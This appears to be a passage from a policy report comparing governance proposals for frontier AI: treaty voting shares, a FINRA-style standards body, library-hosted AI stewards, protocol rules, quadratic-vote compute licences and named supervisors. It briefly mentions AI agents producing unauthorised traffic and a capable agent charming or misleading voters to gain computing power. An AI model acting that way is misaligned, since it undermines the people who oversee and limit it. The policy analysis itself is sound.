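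Intelsat was more commercial. Members invested money, earned a return and voted in proportion to their use of the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions, so it needed the support of at least some Europeans. The US also promised to renegotiate later, and from 1973 its share could not exceed 40%. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

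Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty on this pattern. Members would stop training the largest models outside the project, and any country that trained one without permission would lose all trade related to AI. The US would have 52% of the votes. Enforcement would require two thirds, so the other members, with 48%, could never vote to punish the US. To compensate, the draft would give leaders of the nine founding countries access to off switches for the data centres, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the models.

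| Question | Open global investment | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat (2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules? | The board and voting shareholders, within the home state's law | One government | Member governments together | Member governments, with 52% of votes for the US |
| Whom can a state order? | The company | The home state can order its own staff and contractors. Other states can order nobody. | Contractors, and staff who lack immunity | Contractors and data centres on its territory |
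| Whom can a regulator, court or victim penalise? | The company | Contractors, and the government where it allows lawsuits | Mainly contractors | Contractors. Members can also penalise countries. |
| Does the penalty stop the conduct? | Yes, if the home state orders a halt | Only if the government agrees to stop | If enough members agree | For most countries. Against the US, only the off switches would work. |
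| Can users leave or fork? | Customers can leave and investors can sell, but they have no models to fork. | Other countries can start rival projects. | Members can withdraw and start again. | Countries outside can start rival projects, as the Soviet Union did with satellites, but would lose all trade related to AI. |

In *Open Global Investment*, Algon (2025) rates all three public projects above Bostrom's model at enforcing safety standards, and rates current arrangements lowest. The rating is reasonable for a project in which several governments watch one another, but doubtful for a Manhattan Project, where the officials who want fast results would outrank the ones who check for safety.

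### Three criticisms

Algon groups the objections to open global investment under three headings. The first is that it won't work, because some states do not respect property rights. China restricts foreign investment and has great influence over its companies, and even the US may be unable to make a believable promise to respect them. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the model is to be adopted, not how desirable it is. He also notes that investors still want American financial products such as government bonds. But demand for bonds shows only that investors expect the US to repay its debts, and is weak evidence that a president would leave alone a company he thought decisive in a war. Doubts about adoption also weaken Bostrom's case for choosing this model over fairer ones, which rests largely on its being practical.

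Other critics say that the model won't do enough. They argue that wide shareholding does nothing by itself to prevent misuse or stop an AI from escaping human control, that the version with several companies is hardly different from the current situation, and that the model does not build towards a pause in development. Bostrom answers that governments can add rules on most of these problems and that he means the model only for the period before AI far surpasses people. He accepts that those who want a pause need a different proposal. This is a fair defence of a plan about ownership, but it leaves safety to regulators, who get no new powers under the plan.

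The third objection, from the computer engineer Wei Dai, is that the model would reward the founders and early investors of AGI companies for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom replies that society does not currently tax people for increasing that risk, and that it might be wrong to punish them financially for following the incentives they were given. He thinks moral praise and blame are better tools. He would accept higher taxes, though not rates close to 100%. A higher rate on all very large fortunes would fit his model, because it would not single out AI. Sanders's tax would take half of each AI company and give the state votes on its board, which is much of what Bostrom's pledges are meant to rule out.

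## Proposals for enforcing AI rules without one owner

Bostrom's plan would spread ownership of AI companies but give regulators no new powers. Four proposals published in 2026 deal with enforcement directly. They rely on an industry-funded standards body, a federation of public libraries, limits built into software and chips, and a named person who answers for each important decision.

### A standards body that AI companies pay for

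Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published his plan on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but the law requires nearly all who deal with the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA.

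Hassabis's body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier", regardless of their country of origin or whether their weights are open. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger were serious enough.

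Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board, so no single company would control it. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, because companies that help write a test can train their models to pass it.

The US government would penalize a failed test by keeping the model off the American market. Developers could skip the tests without penalty until the tests became compulsory. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases as soon as it was set up, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

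Industry funding is the obvious weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA's public board members must outnumber its industry members, but public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. The article recommends that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that no industry money fund the work of defining "safe". It also notes that each company currently decides, release by release, what outside evaluators may see.

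The state could also capture the body. Early access to every leading model would make it a target for spies, and intelligence agencies might respond by taking it over in practice. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

### The lesson of Meta's Oversight Board

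The political scientist Allison Stanger calls Hassabis's plan far better than the improvised interventions of 2026 but doubts that it would work. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) bases her objection on the Oversight Board, which Facebook (now Meta) created in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts. The company put more than $200 million into the board and promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. But in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. Stanger concludes that a company can always narrow the remit of an overseer it set up, or end its work.

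Her comparison fits a voluntary body better than it fits FINRA. Meta could change its rules without the board because only Meta's own promises gave the board any power. A broker cannot leave FINRA and carry on as before, and FINRA needs the SEC's approval to change its rules. Sawaf (2026) argues more generally in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that a football team cannot referee its own match, and that established institutions described as self-regulating in fact answer to somebody outside. Whether Stanger is right about Hassabis's plan therefore depends mostly on the government's role in it.

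For a while the government seemed willing. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Hassabis hoped the new body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

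But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the three companies then planned a body without government oversight, hoping to launch it by early 2027. They had not decided what it could do to a company that broke its standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that they were still considering whether the body should test models itself, and that Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety. Without a law, Meta could stay out, and Stanger's objection applies in full to the companies that joined.

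On 29 September the White House announced a different arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made safety commitments (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised four layers of control: technical monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to act on the audits (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The accord has no formal means of enforcement. After a meeting in early December, the White House said that the companies would have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor by the end of December (statement quoted in Sputnik, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026).

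A company that hires its auditor can also replace it, which is the same problem as with credit ratings. The accord may still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead the public. Baker Botts reports that the commission is already investigating several AI developers for possibly deceptive practices. A company that advertised an independent audit and then ignored the results could face action under consumer law. That would penalise the company for breaking its promise but would not necessarily stop it from deploying the model.

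### AI stewards in public libraries

Stanger proposes instead that public libraries host small AI systems, each serving one community. She takes the idea from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green. They call such a system a Kami, after the Japanese spirits that belong to a particular place, and Stanger also calls it a steward.

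In her example, a county historical society keeps a steward that answers questions about a century of deeds, surveys and local newspapers. A resident asks about her grandmother's farm, and the answer cites the box and folder where each document is. If she notices a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive. The steward has a fixed limit on computing power and a three-year charter. If the society's board doesn't vote to renew the charter, the steward shuts down, but the archive remains.

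The United States has about 9,000 public libraries, which already share catalogues and lend to one another without a company in charge. Stanger would connect their stewards through open protocols and let users move their history between providers. People who wanted the most dangerous capabilities would have to prove their identity and location. Libraries might not need a data centre, because Nvidia and Microsoft announced a chip in May that can run a 120-billion-parameter model on a home computer.

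She estimates that a founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost about $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or roughly $10 million per institution, and thinks philanthropy could pay for it. The full network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, paid mostly from public funds. That is up to $15 billion a year, or about 2% of what the largest cloud companies are expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

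The federation resists capture because a company that won over one library board would control only one steward, and users could leave. The expiry date also means that a steward stops by default if its board cannot agree to renew its charter. Suppose a board of five needs four votes for any decision, and each member would support a justified shutdown with probability 0.7, as in the first section. If the board has to vote to stop the steward, it succeeds about 53% of the time. If it has to vote to renew the charter, the steward stops whenever at least two members refuse, which happens about 97% of the time. The drawbacks are that a bad steward may run for years before its charter expires, and that an opponent who wants to close a good one needs to win over only two members.

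### Who disciplines a steward

If an AI steward starts revealing names from sealed adoption records, its board can retire it at once. If the board does nothing, a victim can sue the library or the local government behind it, although American law gives public bodies some immunity. The system therefore has an accountable party, and somebody can also stop the steward by unplugging the machine it runs on.

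Stanger also doesn't say who could discipline the board. The other libraries could disconnect the steward from their shared network, but somebody would need the authority to order this, and the steward would still answer questions at its own terminal. The federation would also need milder penalties to use first, as in the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting commons. The hardest case is a library that lets strangers use dangerous capabilities without checking who they are, because its own users may have no complaint while the victims live somewhere else.

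Funding could undermine the libraries' independence as well. Stanger would not let universities govern the network because they depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits. By the same reasoning, libraries that depended on the federal government for billions of dollars a year might find it hard to refuse its demands. Having thousands of separate boards offers little protection if one funder can pressure them all at once.

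Her evidence is mostly about public deliberation. In 2024 Taiwan's government asked a representative group of 447 citizens how online platforms should deal with deepfake investment scams. After discussion, support for forcing platforms to reveal their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points, while nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content. Legislation followed within months. In Warren County, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents took part in a similar project about the county's future. These cases show that ordinary people can help write sensible rules, but they are weak evidence that a library board can enforce those rules against its own steward. The federation would also have no power over the large laboratories.

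### Rules that work without an order

Hu and Rong address systems that have no board or owner to discipline. They propose building rules into the protocol, so that a forbidden action can't take effect and no authority has to find and punish the culprit afterwards. They compare this to a motorway's central barrier, which stops a car whether or not the driver knows the traffic laws.

Hu and Rong discuss two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004 would create public registers of AI agents, their reputations and checks on their work. An unregistered agent could not build a reputation there, and other agents could not find it. Under ERC-8183, a smart contract would hold a customer's payment for an agent's work, such as a translation, until an evaluator confirmed that the work was acceptable. They stress that both standards are early experiments and bind only agents that choose to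 use them.

In both cases the sanction is exclusion, which the software applies automatically. Exclusion does little for victims. A registered identity belongs to an agent and does not necessarily lead to a person, so if the agent defrauds a customer in some other way, the customer may damage its reputation but still have nobody to sue.

Hu and Rong set four conditions that such a system must meet to be ethically acceptable.

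- Legitimacy: the people who write the rules need some democratic authority to do so. A building code has this because a legislature stands behind it, but a vote of token holders leaves out everyone without tokens.
- Contestability: people must be able to challenge and change the rules, for example through upgrades, forks or expiry dates.
- Transparency: publishing the code is not enough. The designers must also explain its values and trade-offs in language that people can read.
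- Non-domination: the test from the first section applies here too, so control of the protocol must not give anyone arbitrary power over others.

The second and fourth conditions are hard to satisfy together. Nobody can use the code of Tornado Cash's pools to dominate their users, but nobody can correct the code either. Bittensor's key holders can repair a bad rule within hours, but the same power lets them impose one. Any procedure for changing a protocol gives influence to whoever runs the procedure. Hu and Rong accept that no existing proposal meets all four conditions.

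They expect two kinds of failure. Protocol designers and standards bodies could become too powerful, which they call technocratic capture, and agents could move to a network with looser rules. They think the second problem is manageable because a regulator would only have to deal with the makers of chips and core software, who are far easier to find than anonymous operators. But the same companies would be an efficient target for a government that wants control for its own purposes.

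### A vote that issues a compute licence

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a system in which the people an AI agent affects decide together how much computing power it gets. Their decision takes the form of a compute licence, a signed digital permit that the agent's processors need in order to run it. The procedure repeats at regular intervals.

1. Independent evaluators certify that the agent is safe to run and set a ceiling on its computing power that no vote can raise. The company that runs the agent deposits a bond.
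2. Verified people pay into one of two pots, one for running the agent and one for stopping it, using a currency that cannot buy computing power directly. The agent itself cannot contribute.
3. At the deadline, the system takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots on each side and squares the sum. If everyone on a side has paid the same amount, the result is the side's total multiplied by the number of people.
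4. The agent may run if its support reaches a minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. Starting an agent can require a larger margin than letting it continue.
5. If it passes, the agent gets a licence. A larger margin buys more computing power, up to the ceiling. The processors count what the agent uses and stop when the allowance or the licence runs out.
6. Auditors or a court-like body then decide whether the agent caused harm. If it did, the company loses its bond.

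Chandra and colleagues give an example in which five supporters pay 4 units each and one objector pays 36. The supporters pay less in total, 20 units against 36, but their support counts as (5 × √4)² = 100 and the objection counts as 36, so the agent runs.

The next table continues the example over three periods, with invented thresholds. Suppose the agent allocates electricity among a town's car chargers. It needs support of at least 30, as well as a margin of 40 to start and 20 to continue. Each point of margin gives the agent 10 hours of processor time, up to a maximum of 500 hours.

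| Period | Supporters paying 4 each | Support | Opposition | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 100 | 36 | 64 | Starts with 500 hours, because the ceiling cuts 640 to 500 |
| Second | 4 | 64 | 36 | 28 | Continues with 280 hours |
| Third | 3 | 36 | 36 | 0 | No new licence, so it stops |

The formula makes capture by wealth more expensive but does not prevent it. In the first period, the objector could have blocked the agent by paying slightly more than 60. He could also have blocked it with the original 36 by registering one false person and splitting the money equally between the two identities, because the two payments would have counted as (2 × √18)² = 72. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system has checked that every participant is a different human being. Whoever runs that system, or decides who counts as affected, could therefore control the outcome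 without paying anything.

Only victims who had already paid to object can claim a share of the bond. A resident who stayed out of the vote, perhaps because she had never heard of the agent, gets nothing from it. If the company kept within its licence, its liability is capped at the amount of the bond, so she may be worse off than under ordinary product liability law. Chandra and colleagues include this cap to persuade companies to take part.

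They identify manipulation as the main unsolved problem, since a capable agent could gain more computing power by charming or misleading the people who vote on it. They also would not use the method for irreversible dangers, where the evaluators' safety limits must come first, or for general chatbots, which have no definable community of affected people. The method is much better suited to a town's power grid or a shared scientific computer.

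### Who has to control the chips

A compute licence works only if the processor maker builds in a lock, a second party holds the key that signs licences, and a third stops the operator from moving the agent to processors without a lock. A research consortium that owns its computers can arrange most of this itself. For a company that would rather avoid the vote, a government would have to require the locks and police the supply of unlocked processors. So far, this hardware exists mostly as prototypes.

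Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that whoever holds the signing key has the real governing authority. They suggest that the holder be a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group of stakeholders' representatives who must approve each licence together. As with the five trustees in the first section, sharing the key gives little protection if one government can give orders to all the representatives, or to the chip maker.

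The licence also avoids the problem of Tornado Cash, whose pools nobody can stop. A licensed agent stops unless somebody renews its permission, so a regulator does not have to reach its operator in time. However, it lets the key holders easily shut down an agent that a government dislikes.

### A named person and a supervisor who can say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that organisations lose control of AI by setting things up so that nobody can refuse. They want a named person to answer for every consequential decision, including choices made long before a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Before anyone acts on a decision, a record would have to show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The supervisor would read the whole record, and the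 public would get a summary.

Each AI agent would go into a register with a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. This addresses a common kind of neglect, in which an employee sets up an agent and then changes jobs while the agent keeps running.

The sanction would come from an outside supervisor with a team inside each laboratory. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, such as a very large training run, the release of a highly capable model or the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body, so no laboratory would pay its supervisor directly or be able to dismiss it. Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that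 such access still does not let evaluators stop anything.

The proposal is to start with voluntary publication, then move to a contract between the laboratories and the independent body, and finally to a law. Banking developed in a similar way. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through a shared clearing house and could suspend or expel a member that failed its examination.

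A laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract, reorganise itself or move the work abroad, so the proposal's authors consider a law necessary in the end. A supervisor may also fail to use the power it has. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many lesser measures, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The proposal also leaves a gap for open-weight models, because after release there is no company in which to place a supervisor. Three of the authors work on tools for this kind of decision review and so might profit from the idea, but they disclose this, and the historical cases do not depend on their word.

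Speed may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A named decision-maker with full authority would not have understood it any sooner. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want laboratories to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to state in advance which checks must finish before the next step.

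### One person responsible, many owners

A person can be responsible for a decision even when ownership is dispersed, as long as that person actually makes it. A listed company may have millions of shareholders and still have one executive who approves a product. The Agentic AI Foundation could record which maintainer approved each change to the Model Context Protocol and who objected. Bittensor's foundation could publish the names of the people who sign each upgrade. Neither step would affect who owns the system or how many votes a change needs.

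Responsibility is harder to assign when a group decides by voting. If three of five trustees approve a release, it would be unfair to hold one of them responsible for the whole decision. Each trustee can answer for their own vote, and one person can answer for carrying out the decision and watching for trouble. That person needs the power to pause the release, because otherwise they would be blamed for problems they could not stop. The pause should end after a few days unless an outside body extends it, so that it does not become a permanent veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest this rule for emergency stops.

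No arrangement of this kind works for a system that nobody can stop. Hu and Rong borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the human who absorbs the blame for a machine they can't control. Naming someone as responsible for a running copy of an open-weight model, or for Tornado Cash's pools today, would put that person in this position. The person named should be whoever uploaded the weights or gave up the keys, because that was the last decision anyone controlled. It is fair to require that person to explain why their decision left no way to prevent abuse, as the Dutch court required of Alexey Pertsev.

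Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that publishing who holds which power also shows anyone trying to capture the system whom to pressure. Separating the person who decides from the supervisor who can refuse gives some protection, because anyone who wants a dangerous model released must then win over both, although a government that wants to block a model for political reasons still needs to win over only one.

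### The four proposals and the five questions

The first column assumes that the law makes the standards body's tests compulsory, as Hassabis eventually wanted.

| Question | Standards body | Library stewards | Compute licence | Named person and supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules? | The body's board, under federal oversight | Each library's board for its own steward | Whoever sets the thresholds and decides who may vote | The laboratories and the independent body by contract, later a legislature |
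| Whom can a state order? | The body and the developers | Libraries and their funders | Key holders, chip makers and operators | Laboratories, named decision-makers and supervisors |
| Whom can a regulator, court or victim penalise? | The developer | The library or its local government | The operator, but only up to its bond if it kept to the licence | The laboratory, and the named person where the law allows |
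| Does the penalty stop the conduct? | In the US market, yes, except for weights already released | Yes, if the board or a court acts | Yes, unless the operator has unlocked processors | Yes, if the supervisor acts in time and the laboratory stays in the contract |
| Can users leave or fork? | They can leave. Developers can sell elsewhere. | Yes, and they can take their history with them. | They can leave, but a fork needs its own licence or unlocked processors. | They can leave. A laboratory can withdraw until a law prevents it. |
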